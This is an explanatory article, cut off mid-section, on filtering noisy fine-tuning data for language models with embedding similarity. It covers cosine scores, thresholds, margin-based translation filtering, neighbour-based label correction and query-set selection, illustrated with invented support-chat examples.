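# Using Embedding Similarity Scores to Filter Noisy Fine-Tuning Data for Language Models

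## Embeddings, similarity scores and noisy fine-tuning data

Embedding-based filtering is a way to choose which examples to train a language model on. An embedding model turns each example into a vector, a list of numbers, and a short calculation on two vectors gives a score for how similar the two texts are. The people preparing the data then use these scores to remove or rank examples. The method is used mostly in fine-tuning, where developers take a language model already trained on a very large body of general text and train it further on a smaller set of examples.

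### Where bad examples come from

Most fine-tuning examples pair a prompt with a response. For each pair, training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the response more probable after that prompt. Training does not check whether the response is true, so false answers become more probable too.

Developers draw these pairs from pools too big to read. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compared two open collections, Tulu-3-SFT-Mix with 0.94 million examples and SmolTalk with about 1.1 million. Together they draw on older datasets, real users' requests and a lot of text from other language models, and the teams that built them had already filtered both for quality. In the study, a language model graded about 10% of the prompts "poor" or "very poor" because they lacked context or their instructions were unclear.

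Noise is the usual word for bad examples, which include wrong answers, responses that belong to other prompts, wrong labels, garbled text and off-topic material. The faults vary with how the data was made. The call-centre transcripts behind *Call2Instruct* (2026) contained misheard words, strings of meaningless terms where the line had been silent, and misaligned speaker turns, which can easily attach an answer to the wrong question. Questions written by a language model often refer to a table or document that isn't there. In *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*, Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026) screened 706,699 generated finance questions for this fault and kept 440,183.

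Human annotators also make mistakes. Ying and Thomas found in *Label Errors in BANKING77* that over 1,400 of the 10,003 training messages in a popular customer-service dataset may be mislabeled, and removing those messages improved their classifier. The rate varies a lot between datasets. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used a model to audit three email collections and flagged 1% of one and 22% of another, though nobody had checked the flags by hand.

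False statements are harder to spot when they are written fluently. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) traces a student-advice model's errors to its training data, where a larger model had described degree programmes that do not exist, such as an "MS in Data Science at Harvard Medical School". After fine-tuning, the advice model invented a programme at Stanford.

Some kinds of this noise do more harm than others. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports experiments that corrupted 20% to 40% of the training data for three small or older models. With 40% of the sentiment labels flipped, the accuracy of Qwen2-0.5B fell from 94.4% to 57.7%, but with typing errors at the same rate it was 94.2%. Wrong outputs usually did the most harm across tasks, although Llama-2 did slightly better with 30% of labels flipped than with none. In *How Much of Your Data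 Can Suck?* (2025), GPT-4o lost both accuracy and safety once a tenth of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. This makes filtering harder, because the examples that look worst may do the least harm.

### Six examples

Suppose an online clothes shop wants to fine-tune a support assistant. Real support data mixes several tasks. The public datasets in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) include chatbot replies, answers to product questions, and 26,872 messages to sort into 27 "intents", the things customers want. The shop's candidate pool, the full set of examples it will select from, is much smaller.

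| Name | Prompt | Response | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | How do I reset my password? | Choose "Forgot password" on the sign-in page and follow the link in the email. | None |
| Salmon | What goes in a marinade for salmon? | Soy sauce, honey and ginger. Leave the fish in it for twenty minutes. | Off-topic |
| Parcel | Where is my parcel? | You can pay by card or by bank transfer. | Answers another prompt |
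| Charge | Give the intent of this message: "You took the money twice for one order." | Delivery delay | Wrong label; the right one is "duplicate payment" |
| Jacket | How long do I have to return a jacket? | You have 90 days from delivery, and we refund the full price. | Fluent but false; the shop allows 30 days |
| Password again | I've forgotten my password. How can I set a new one? | Click "Forgot password" where you sign in, then open the link we email you. | Near-repeat of Password |

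### From text to vector

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. The vector a layer outputs for a token is called a hidden state. Comparing whole texts requires a single vector for each, and the most common way to get one is to average the hidden states of the text's tokens.

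A sentence encoder is a model trained to make these averages useful for comparing texts. EmbeddingGemma, a small encoder from Google described in *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025), has 24 layers and produces 768 numbers for each token. It averages them over the text, then applies two linear maps, one up to 3,072 numbers and one back down to 768. Its training data consists of pairs of related texts, such as a search query and a passage that answers it. The main training loss falls when a query's vector is close to that of its own passage and far from those of the other passages in the batch. Which texts get similar vectors therefore depends on the pairs the trainers chose.

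This training brings similarity scores closer to human judgment. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared embedding similarity with human ratings of how alike two sentences are. Plain averages of the hidden states of BERT, a language model of the time, had a mean rank correlation of 54.81 with the ratings, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. That was worse than averaging an older kind of fixed word vector (61.32). After training on pairs of sentences, the same model reached 74.89. Embeddings also made comparisons much faster. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours when BERT had to process every pair jointly, and about 5 seconds when it embedded each sentence once and the embeddings were then compared. Without that speedup, filtering a pool of millions of examples this way would be impractical.

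The alternative is to skip the encoder and average the hidden states of an ordinary language model, often the one to be fine-tuned. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, do this in a method called RDS+. They give later tokens more weight because each token's hidden state in such a model depends only on the text up to that point. BERT's poor results in 2019 don't settle whether this is a bad idea, because they measured agreement with human judgments of sentence similarity rather than success at picking useful training data.

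### Cosine similarity

The usual score for two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths. For (3,4) and (4,3), the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3,4) and (−4,3), the dot product is −12 + 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at right angles. The score runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Length doesn't affect it, so (3,4) and (6,8), which point in the same direction, score exactly 1. The calculation is the same for vectors with 768 entries.

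### Four comparisons

A cosine needs two texts, and a filter can choose the second one in four ways.

A similarity score can compare the prompt and response within a single example. The developer embeds each separately and takes the cosine. Parcel should score low because its prompt is about delivery and its response is about payment. Jacket should score high, and would probably score about the same if its response gave the correct 30 days. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, also judge responses against their prompts, but without embeddings. They collect several responses to each prompt and keep the one with the highest probability under the model they are about to train.

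Charge is easier to catch by looking at its neighbours, the examples whose embeddings lie closest. In a pool of thousands of support messages, those nearest to "You took the money twice" would mostly be labelled "duplicate payment", and a "delivery delay" among them would stand out. Six examples are too few for this check, which needs a dense pool where most of the neighbours are correctly labelled. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) describes a method that first sets aside examples whose embeddings stay far from their assigned label during training. It then finds their nearest neighbours among the remaining examples and uses those to build a weighted list of labels that might be the true one. This is meant to correct the example's label, whereas a filter would drop the example.

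The salmon recipe is noise only because it is irrelevant to what the shop wants. The developer therefore has to supply a query set, a small sample of examples that represents the target task, and score each candidate against it. A query set can be tiny. For GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, Ivison and colleagues used 8 examples to search a pool of 5.8 million.

Password again would pass all of these checks, because its response fits its prompt, it is consistent with its neighbours, and it resembles what customers ask. Finding it requires a comparison with the rest of the pool. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, has one tool for identical texts and another for texts that share most of their short character sequences. A third uses embeddings to find semantic duplicates, which are examples that say the same thing in different words. Comparing every pair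 in a large pool is slow, so SemDeDup, a method summarised in *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), sorts the embeddings into clusters and looks for duplicates only within each cluster.

A high cosine similarity to the query set is therefore a reason to keep an example, but a high similarity between two examples in the pool is a reason to discard one of them.

### Thresholds and budgets

Suppose the six examples have these invented similarity scores against the shop's query set: Password 0.84, Password again 0.83, Jacket 0.78, Charge 0.66, Parcel 0.61, Salmon 0.15. The developer could set a threshold, the minimum score for keeping an example. A threshold of 0.5 removes only Salmon. The developer could instead set a selection budget, the number of examples to keep, and take the highest-scoring ones. A budget of three keeps one good example (Password), a repeat of it (Password again) and a false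 one (Jacket).

A threshold doesn't fix how many examples are kept, and on a clean pool it may remove almost nothing. A budget does fix the number, so it will let in bad examples if the pool is full of them. Some methods use both. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) ranks candidates by its own measure of informativeness, then works down the list, skipping any candidate too close to one already selected, until the budget is full. On the shop's scores, that rule would replace "Password again" with "Charge", which has the wrong label.

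Thresholds also transfer poorly between projects. Hayrapetyan and colleagues removed near-repeats at a cosine distance of 0.1, which is a similarity of 0.9. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which covers prompts for image generation and uses a different encoder, sets the cut-off at 0.8. One remedy is to calibrate the threshold by hand. *GoodPoint* (2026) sorted pairs of comments on scientific papers into seven bands of similarity, had three annotators judge whether sampled pairs made the same point, and discarded the bands where fewer than one pair in ten matched. This produced two cut-offs, 0.55 for two human comments and 0.45 for a human comment and a model's.

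### What a filter has to beat

A model trained on a filtered set may do well even if the filter didn't help, because a smaller set might have been enough anyway. To check this, a second model can be trained on the same number of examples, drawn at random from the same pool. In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 16-billion-parameter model on two million examples and got an average of 83.25 on four benchmarks. With 3.5% of the data, the average was 82.60 when RDS+ chose the examples and 82.58 when they were chosen at random. Their own variant, which compresses the embeddings before comparing them, reached 83.96, and this result is worth attention because it is 1.4 points above random.

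A single random sample can give good results by chance, so Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, drew three random samples, trained a model on each and averaged the results. They also want studies to report the model's performance without fine-tuning, because in some of their settings even the strongest selection methods failed to improve on it.

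Whether embedding-based selection beats random selection also depends on how the random sample is drawn. Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples from a pool in which about 70% of the data came from a single source. A plain random sample led to an average score of 44.5, selection with one strong sentence encoder led to 45.3, and a random sample drawn evenly from all the sources led to 47.5.

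Perplexity is another cheap rival. It measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model assigns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ to the $n$ tokens as they come, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

Two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8 give a perplexity of 4, the same as if each had probability 1/4. Perplexity can be computed for a single example, without a query set. A garbled transcript should get a high value, while Salmon, a recipe in ordinary English, should get a low one. It is less clear which values to keep. *InstructDiff* (2026) tests three baselines, which keep the tenth of the data with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity.

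People who select fine-tuning data disagree about how to use similarity scores. Some take low similarity between a prompt and its response, or between an example and its neighbours, as a sign that the example is bad. Others use similarity to find useful examples, keeping the candidates closest to a sample of the target task. A third group treats high similarity within the pool as redundancy and removes the repeats. Sceptics argue that selecting at random, by perplexity or by gradient similarity (how similar the parameter updates from two examples would be in training) works as well or better.

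## The view that low similarity exposes bad examples

In the shop's pool, the response in Parcel has nothing to do with its prompt, and the label on Charge differs from the label on similar messages. Nobody could find either fault by reading one piece of text alone, because "You can pay by card or by bank transfer" is a good sentence and "delivery delay" is a real intent. Many errors in training data combine parts that are fine separately but wrong together. People who filter by low similarity argue that finding such errors requires a comparison, and that embeddings make this possible with little compute. The developer doesn't need a collection of known errors or a query set.

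### Sentence pairs in translation

The method comes from machine translation. A translation system learns from pairs of sentences, and the largest collections of pairs are built from web text by software that matches likely translations. Some of the matched pairs are fluent sentences on the same subject that mean different things. Schwenk (2018) pointed out in *Filtering and Mining Parallel Data in a Joint Multilingual Space* that choosing sentences from the right subject area does not necessarily remove these pairs.

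Schwenk's remedy was to train a single encoder for nine European languages. During training, the encoder turned a sentence into a vector, and decoders had to produce the sentence's translations from that vector. The encoder received no information about the input language, and sentences with the same meaning ended up with similar vectors whatever their language. Schwenk then discarded the decoders and used the encoder to measure the distance between the two sentences in each pair, since a large distance suggested a bad translation.

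Schwenk tested the method on a standard English-German training set, with 2.1 million pairs from human translators and 2.4 million from a web crawl. Schwenk first used simple rules to remove crawled sentences with more than three commas (often lists of names, on which the distance was unreliable), sentences of 50 words or more, and text in the wrong language. Schwenk then tried several distance thresholds on the remaining crawled pairs. The best one reduced the full set to 3.4 million pairs, a cut of about 25%.

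The metric was BLEU, which counts how many of the short word sequences in a machine translation also occur in a human one and penalises output that is too short. It runs from 0 to 100, and researchers usually take a one-point gain seriously.

| Training data | Pairs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 2.1 million | 21.87 |
| Human translations and all crawled pairs | 4.5 million | 24.75 |
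| The same, after the simple rules | 4.0 million | 24.82 |
| The same, after the rules and the distance threshold | 3.4 million | 25.06 |

The whole procedure gained 0.31 points, 0.07 from the simple rules and 0.24 from the embeddings. The gain was small, though it came with a quarter less training data. The crawled pairs had added almost 3 points before filtering, so the good pairs among them helped much more than the bad ones hurt. Stricter thresholds lowered the score because they removed too much data.

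### The ratio margin

A fixed threshold works only if a given similarity means the same thing across the data. Schwenk had already found that the best distance threshold varied by language pair in a separate task, finding translations in large collections of unpaired sentences. It was 0.50 for English and German but 0.64 for English and Chinese.

The problem also occurs when the source sentences are all in the same language. *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings* (Artetxe and Schwenk, 2018) gives the example of a French sentence that lists farm products such as tea, rice, camphor and silk. The nearest English sentence, with a cosine of 0.818, lists wheat, potatoes and cotton, so it is not a translation. Another French sentence has a correct translation in the collection, but the cosine between them is only 0.737. Any threshold low enough to keep the good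 pair also keeps the bad one.

Comparing each pair's score with the scores of the other candidates reveals the bad pair, because a correct translation should stand out from the alternatives. For the farm sentence, the next three English sentences score 0.817, 0.814 and 0.808, because many sentences list crops and the encoder gives them similar embeddings. For the other French sentence, the next-best candidate scores 0.499.

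Take a sentence $x$ and its supposed translation $y$. Find the $k$ sentences in the other language that are nearest to $x$, and add up their cosines with $x$. Do the same for $y$. That gives $2k$ cosines, and their average is the similarity that $x$ and $y$ have to their closest candidates in general. The ratio margin divides the pair's own cosine by this average:

$$\text{margin}(x,y) = \frac{\cos(x,y)}{\frac{1}{2k}\left(\sum_{z \in N_k(x)} \cos(x,z) + \sum_{z \in N_k(y)} \cos(y,z)\right)}$$

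Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of $x$'s $k$ nearest neighbours in the other language, without duplicates. Artetxe and Schwenk use $k = 4$, so the denominator is an average of eight cosines. A margin close to 1 means that $y$ is about as close to $x$ as the other candidates.

Suppose one pair has a cosine of 0.80 and a neighbour average of 0.78. Its margin is 0.80/0.78 = 1.03. A second pair has a cosine of 0.70 and a neighbour average of 0.50, so its margin is 0.70/0.50 = 1.40. A cosine threshold of 0.75 would keep only the first pair, and a margin threshold of 1.2 would keep only the second.

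Artetxe and Schwenk compared the two scores by using each to find translations among unpaired sentences, only 2% to 3% of which had one. They measured success by F1, which combines precision (the share of selected pairs that are correct) with recall (the share of correct pairs that are selected). Replacing plain cosine with the margin raised the best F1 from 82.8 to 94.8 for English and German, and from 80.9 to 91.9 for English and French. Subtracting the neighbour average instead of dividing by it did almost as well, so most of the benefit comes from using the neighbours rather than from the division.

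They then filtered ParaCrawl, a web crawl with 4.59 billion English-German pairs. Removing duplicates and applying simple rules left 64.4 million, and they kept the 10 million with the highest margins. A translation system trained on these reached 31.2 BLEU, compared with 30.05 for the best official filtered version, which has 17.4 million pairs. This comparison doesn't isolate the margin's effect, because the two versions also differ in size and earlier cleaning, and the experiment didn't test a random sample of 10 million pairs. A comparison with an earlier team's results gives slightly more support. That team gained 0.5 points by adding ParaCrawl data to the standard training set, while adding the margin-filtered data with the same model design gained about 2.4.

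Chaudhary, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Low-Resource Corpus Filtering using Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, tried the margin on Nepali and Sinhala, which have much less clean text for training an encoder than German does. They entered a shared task whose organisers supplied very noisy crawled text, asked each team to score every sentence pair, and trained translation systems on the best-scoring pairs, up to 1 million or 5 million English words. At 1 million words, their entry beat the next best by 1.3 BLEU for Nepali and 1.4 for Sinhala. At 5 million words, another team's system was ahead in both languages. All of these translations were poor, with no official score above 7, so the result only bears on ranking very noisy data.

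The Nepali experiments also tested how much the encoder matters. A ready-made encoder for 93 languages, not including Nepali, led to 6.06 BLEU at the smaller budget, slightly below the 6.12 of the best rival method that the team ran. An encoder trained on the task's own clean data, which included 573,000 Nepali-English pairs, led to 7.37. Embeddings therefore had an advantage only when the encoder had been trained on Nepali.

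### Labels and their neighbours

Charge needs the neighbour check instead, because a customer's message may not resemble the name of its category. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2022) formalises the assumption behind this check by requiring that an example and its $k$ nearest neighbours all have the same true label with probability at least $1 - \delta_k$. If $\delta_k$ is small and labelling errors are scattered, the true label should be the majority label in most neighbourhoods.

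The usual alternative is to train a classifier on the noisy labels and look for examples where its predictions differ from the labels. But the classifier may memorise the wrong labels and reproduce them. The best argument for checking neighbours instead is that an encoder that was never trained on those labels can't have memorised them.

Zhu and colleagues offer two algorithms. The voting algorithm works as follows:

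1. Embed every example and find its ten nearest neighbours.
2. Count the labels on the example and its neighbours, and turn the counts into shares.
3. Flag the example if the label with the largest share is not its own.

Suppose eight of the eleven labels around Charge are "duplicate payment", two are "delivery delay" (including Charge's own) and one is "refund status". The algorithm flags Charge because the label with the most votes, "duplicate payment", differs from Charge's own.

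Voting treats a narrow win the same as a landslide. The ranking algorithm keeps the size of the majority and compares it across the dataset:

1. Compute the same label shares.
2. Take the cosine between the list of shares and a list that has 1 for the example's own label and 0 for every other label.
3. Sort the examples within each label by this score.
4. Estimate what fraction of the examples with that label are wrong, and flag that fraction from the bottom of the list.

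Charge scores $2/\sqrt{8^2 + 2^2 + 1^2} = 0.24$. With the right label, the counts would be nine, one and one, and it would score $9/\sqrt{9^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} = 0.99$. The score is a cosine because the raw share of an example's label can mislead. Suppose one example has shares of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and carries the second label, while another has shares of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 and carries the first. The first example is probably mislabelled, since most of its neighbours have another label, yet its own label has the larger share (0.4 against 0.34). The cosines are 0.55 and 0.59, which rank the suspicious example lower.

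The fraction in the last step comes from Bayes' rule. If 10% of the shop's messages are really about delivery delays, annotators recognise 90% of those, and 12% of all messages carry the label, then the chance that the label is right is 0.9 × 0.10 / 0.12 = 0.75. So the algorithm would flag the bottom quarter of the "delivery delay" messages. The shop gets the 12% by counting labels. The algorithm estimates the other two figures from how often neighbours' labels agree, a method also used below for ratings.

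Zhu and colleagues tested both algorithms on photographs. In one set of 50,000 images in ten classes, crowd workers had mislabelled about 16%. Ranking found the errors with an F1 of 83.3 and voting with 82.3, while the best of four methods that trained on the noisy labels reached 65.0. Part of this lead came from the encoder. When every method started from the same strong pretrained encoder, ranking scored 87.5 and the best competing method 83.2, and on a harder set with 100 classes one competing method scored slightly higher than ranking.

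The choice of encoder made a large difference to the neighbour check. Ranking reached 98.4 on the ten-class set with an encoder trained on the correct labels, but only 60.0 with one trained on the images of the 100-class set. The check does not need every neighbour to share an image's true class, only a majority. With the strong pretrained encoder, all ten neighbours shared the true class for only 64% of images in the ten-class set and 20% in the 100-class set, yet the F1 scores were 87.5 and 79.2.

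Removing the flagged images also helped training. On a million photographs of clothing with labels from the web, dropping 30% of the data raised test accuracy from 70.3% to 72.5%.

*A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) applies the idea to text and repairs labels rather than dropping examples. Its system, Relabeler, first sets aside every example whose label differs from the one its neighbours vote for. This can set aside correctly labelled examples near the border between two classes, because their neighbours may well belong to the other class. Relabeler therefore trains a classifier on the remaining examples and restores any example whose existing label matches the classifier's prediction. It repeats this until no more examples are restored.

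For each remaining suspect $x$ with label $\tilde{y}$, Relabeler chooses the label $y$ that makes this product largest:

$$P(y \mid x) \cdot P(\tilde{y} \mid x, y)$$

The first factor, how likely $y$ is given the text, comes from the same classifier. The second is how likely an annotator would be to write $\tilde{y}$ if the truth were $y$. To estimate it, Relabeler trains one model to imitate the labels on the suspects, uses that model to put realistic errors into the clean examples, and trains another model on the result. For Charge, the second factor would make "duplicate payment" more likely if people often confused it with "delivery delay", and less likely if they rarely did.

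Nguyen and colleagues added artificial errors to five datasets and compared Relabeler with two versions of an earlier tool that uses neighbours both to detect and to repair errors. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels left after repair for two of the datasets, one of news articles and one of source code.

| Dataset | Wrong at the start | After neighbour voting or ranking | After Relabeler |
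|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 40 | 29.7 to 31.6 | 14.0 |
| News articles, 4 topics | 20 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Source code, 2 classes | 40 | 44.7 to 45.7 | 36.4 |
| Source code, 2 classes | 20 | 38.9 to 42.6 | 19.9 |

On news, the neighbour methods help and the extra classifier helps more. A classifier trained on the repaired news labels reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for one trained on the original noisy labels. On code with 20% label errors, Relabeler barely helped, and the neighbour methods roughly doubled the number of wrong labels. Fewer than one in four of the ranking version's changes were correct. Text embeddings capture news topics well because articles on the same topic share vocabulary. The code results suggest that programs with similar embeddings often belonged to different classes, in which case a neighbour vote replaces correct labels with wrong ones.

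A developer can check this risk before filtering by taking a few hundred examples with verified labels and counting how often their nearest neighbours have the same label. If they seldom do, the neighbour check is useless for that task. The shop's 27 intents are probably closer to news topics than to code, but some pairs of intents will be hard to separate. The check will also flag correct examples that have few similar examples in the pool, a problem that a later section discusses.

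### Ratings of instruction data

Most instruction data has no labels to compare, but it often has quality scores from a language model, which can also be wrong. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents DS2, a method that treats these scores as noisy labels and uses neighbours to correct them. Zhu and Liu, who worked on the image experiments, also worked on DS2.

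The pool has 300,000 examples from five public datasets. A language model rates each one from 0 to 5 for properties such as rarity, complexity and informativeness. An encoder then turns each example, prompt and response together, into one vector. DS2 assumes that an example and its two nearest neighbours should have the same score.

A score transition matrix $T$, with six rows and six columns, describes the rater's mistakes. The entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example whose true score is $i$ gets the rating $j$. A perfect rater's matrix would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Nobody knows the true scores, but how often neighbours get the same rating gives evidence about the matrix.

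Suppose there were just two grades, good and bad, in equal numbers, and the rater got 10% of examples wrong at random. Two neighbours with the same true grade would get matching ratings 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. With 30% wrong, they would match 58% of the time. So if the ratings match 82% of the time, and the rater is right more often than not, we can infer that the error rate is 10% without checking any examples.

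Six grades mean many more unknowns, so pairs aren't enough and DS2 also counts triples. If $p_i$ is the share of examples whose true score is $i$, and errors on neighbouring examples are independent, then the share of triples with ratings $a$, $b$ and $c$ should be

$$P(a,b,c) = \sum_{i=0}^{5} p_i \, T_{ia} \, T_{ib} \, T_{ic}$$

The left side comes from counting ratings. DS2 finds the $p$ and $T$ that best fit the counts for single ratings, pairs and triples together. For GPT-4o-mini, the estimated errors were mostly between adjacent scores. The estimated errors for the two smaller raters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were more frequent and more scattered.

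The matrix describes the dataset as a whole and doesn't identify which ratings are bad. DS2 therefore ranks examples by how well their ratings agree with their neighbours' ratings, uses the matrix and Bayes' rule to decide how many to change, and gives those a new score based on their neighbours' ratings. Because 3 is a very common rating, this would lower many good examples to 3, so DS2 makes only the corrections that have enough support. It then selects the examples with the highest corrected scores, breaking ties in favour of those farthest from their neighbours. Distance from the neighbours thus makes an example more likely to be selected, and only a rating unlike theirs is treated as suspicious.

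Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 selected examples and averaged its results on five benchmarks.

| Rater | Original ratings | Corrected ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.2 | 61.4 |

Random selection of 10,000 examples gave 57.4, and training on all 300,000 gave 57.7. Selecting the examples farthest from their neighbours, without any ratings, gave 57.3. Correcting the ratings adds 0.4 to 1.2 points, and the rest of the lead over random selection comes from the ratings and the preference for unusual examples. Corrected ratings also improved two other selection methods, by 1.4 and 0.9 points, so the gains are less likely to be due to luck.

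The weak point is the assumption that neighbouring examples deserve the same score. Pang and colleagues concede that a small change in wording can make a response wrong while barely changing its embedding. They reply that their ratings cover more than correctness, and that the matrix averages over the whole pool, so a few bad neighbourhoods have little effect. This reply supports the estimate of $T$ more strongly than the correction of any single example.

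In a later study, *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) split about 300,000 examples from the same five datasets by DS2's corrected score and trained models on each part. Mistral-7B averaged 50.3 after training on the high-scoring part and 45.7 after training on the low-scoring part, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 56.0 and 51.8, so the scores are clearly informative. But Llama did slightly better with the full set (56.8) than with the high-scoring part, and it also did better with some selections of 54,888 examples from the low-scoring part. The best of these selections took the longest responses and reached 57.0. A low corrected score is therefore a poor reason to discard an example permanently.

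### Words far from the centre

Comparing an example with an average is simpler than finding its neighbours. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) averages the embeddings of a few real examples of each class and keeps the synthetic examples closest to their class average to train a safety classifier. Good synthetic examples mostly had a cosine similarity of 0.60 to 1.00 with that average.

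Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Token-Level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-Tuning Datasets*, apply the idea to single tokens. They start from the premise that fine-tuning trains the model on every token of a response, including those that teach it nothing about the task. Their method, XTF, leaves these tokens in the text but excludes them from the training loss, so the model still reads them but doesn't learn to produce them.

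To find off-topic tokens, XTF averages embedding vectors from the training data to get a centre for the subject, such as school mathematics. It then measures the distance from that centre to each token's vector, taken before the model considers context. A clustering algorithm groups the tokens by distance. The farthest group is mostly symbols that stand for spaces, so XTF keeps it and masks the next farthest. It also masks tokens that get very little of the model's attention and those the model already predicts with a probability above 95%.

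The researchers tested XTF on seven models, some trained in two ways, making ten set-ups in total. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, average accuracy was 37.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 45.7% with XTF. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, it was 30.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.1% with XTF. The best competing method averaged 41.4% on GSM8K and 33.7% on PubMedQA.

They also switched the three criteria on and off for three models on both tasks, which shows how much of this is due to distance from the centre.

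| Tokens masked | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.7 |
| Low attention | 32.0 |
| Far from the centre | 33.3 |
| Already predictable | 34.5 |
| Low attention or already predictable | 36.1 |
| All three kinds | 40.9 |

(The paper prints 40.1 for the last row, but that row's six results average 40.9.) Distance alone added 2.6 points, and adding it to the other two criteria gained 4.8. But for the Llama model on medical questions, distance alone made no difference, and all three criteria together added only one point.

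These experiments used only 500 to 3,000 training examples, and accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning was often very low, so there was a lot of room to improve. None of the seven baselines masked the same number of tokens at random, so part of the gain may come simply from training on fewer tokens. XTF also targets a different fault from the other methods in this section. Because it compares tokens without their context, a word gets the same distance wherever it occurs. XTF can therefore pick out words that are marginal to the subject, but not a word that is right in one answer and wrong in another.

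### From translations to responses

Translation is the easiest case for a similarity filter because a good translation means the same as its source, and the encoder was trained to give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors.

A good response has no such fixed relation to its prompt. The analogy holds fairly well for plain questions, because many encoders, including EmbeddingGemma, learn from pairs of queries and passages that answer them. Such an encoder should place a question about parcels near text about deliveries and far from text about bank transfers. The analogy is weaker for other tasks. The right response to "Is 91 a prime number?" is "No", which would also answer thousands of other questions. A good poem about autumn may never mention the season. If the prompt is a long complaint and the response is a two-word intent label, their cosine similarity may depend more on the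 difference in length and style than on whether the label is right.

High similarity can also be a bad sign, since a response that only repeats the prompt has a cosine similarity of 1. Translation researchers faced this problem early because crawled data contains many "translations" that are copies of the source. They used separate rules to remove these copies. Artetxe and Schwenk removed pairs that shared at least half their words, and Chaudhary and colleagues set the limit at 60%. A filter for instruction data would need a similar rule, with exceptions for tasks such as proofreading, where the right response may be almost identical to the text in the prompt.

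The ratio margin might solve part of the problem, because it would compare a response with the responses closest to the same prompt. If short answers all have low cosines with their prompts, a low cosine is no longer suspicious. But the threshold would have to change. Artetxe and Schwenk acknowledge that the margin penalises sentences with many paraphrases in the collection, and argue that such sentences are rare. They are normal in a support pool. Suppose Password's prompt and response have a cosine of 0.80, and the pool holds dozens of similar exchanges, so that the neighbour average is 0.79. Its margin is 1.01. Parcel, with a cosine of 0.35 and a neighbour average of 0.76, has a margin of 0.46. A threshold of 1.2, which might suit translations, would discard both, even though their margins are easy to tell apart. The shop should look for margins well below 1 instead.

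None of the experiments described in this section tests this view. DS2's data comes closest to what a test would need, but DS2 embeds prompt and response as a single vector, so it can't measure how well the two fit together. A proper test would score a pool of instruction data by prompt-response cosine and by margin, train a model on the best-scoring part under each measure, and compare the results with those from random samples of the same size. It would also need to report question answering, classification and open-ended writing separately, because an average could hide that a filter improves question answering but makes open-ended writing much worse. Even a filter that caught every mismatch would keep the Jacket example, because its false answer fits the question.

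## The view that similarity to target examples finds useful data

People who rank a pool by closeness to a query set mainly want to remove off-topic examples such as Salmon. In a large public pool, most examples may be off-topic for any one task. They argue that a developer usually knows what the model is for and can describe it with a few examples.

### Why closeness should help

Ivison, Smith and colleagues (2022) gave this view early support in *Data-Efficient Finetuning Using Cross-Task Nearest Neighbors*. They drew training data from P3, a public collection of many language tasks written as prompts. For each of 14 target datasets, they took up to 1,000 examples without answers, used a language model's hidden states to find each example's 500 nearest neighbours in P3, and trained a three-billion-parameter model on those neighbours. The neighbours never made up more than 2% of P3. On 12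 of the 14 datasets, the resulting model beat T0-3B, a model of the same size trained on a broad mix from P3, by 3% to 30%. On one task, finding the paragraphs of a research paper that answer a question, the model trained on neighbours scored 28.5, compared with 19.9 for T0-3B and 17.9 for a model trained on an equally large random sample.

One explanation is interference, in which training on unrelated tasks makes a model worse at the target task. T0-3B did little better than chance on some targets, while models trained on the neighbours did clearly better. Most tasks in the pool also supplied no neighbours for any target. But a balanced random sample was a stronger baseline than a plain one. On a set of legal questions it scored 38.7, compared with 37.2 for the neighbours and 19.0 for the plain random sample.

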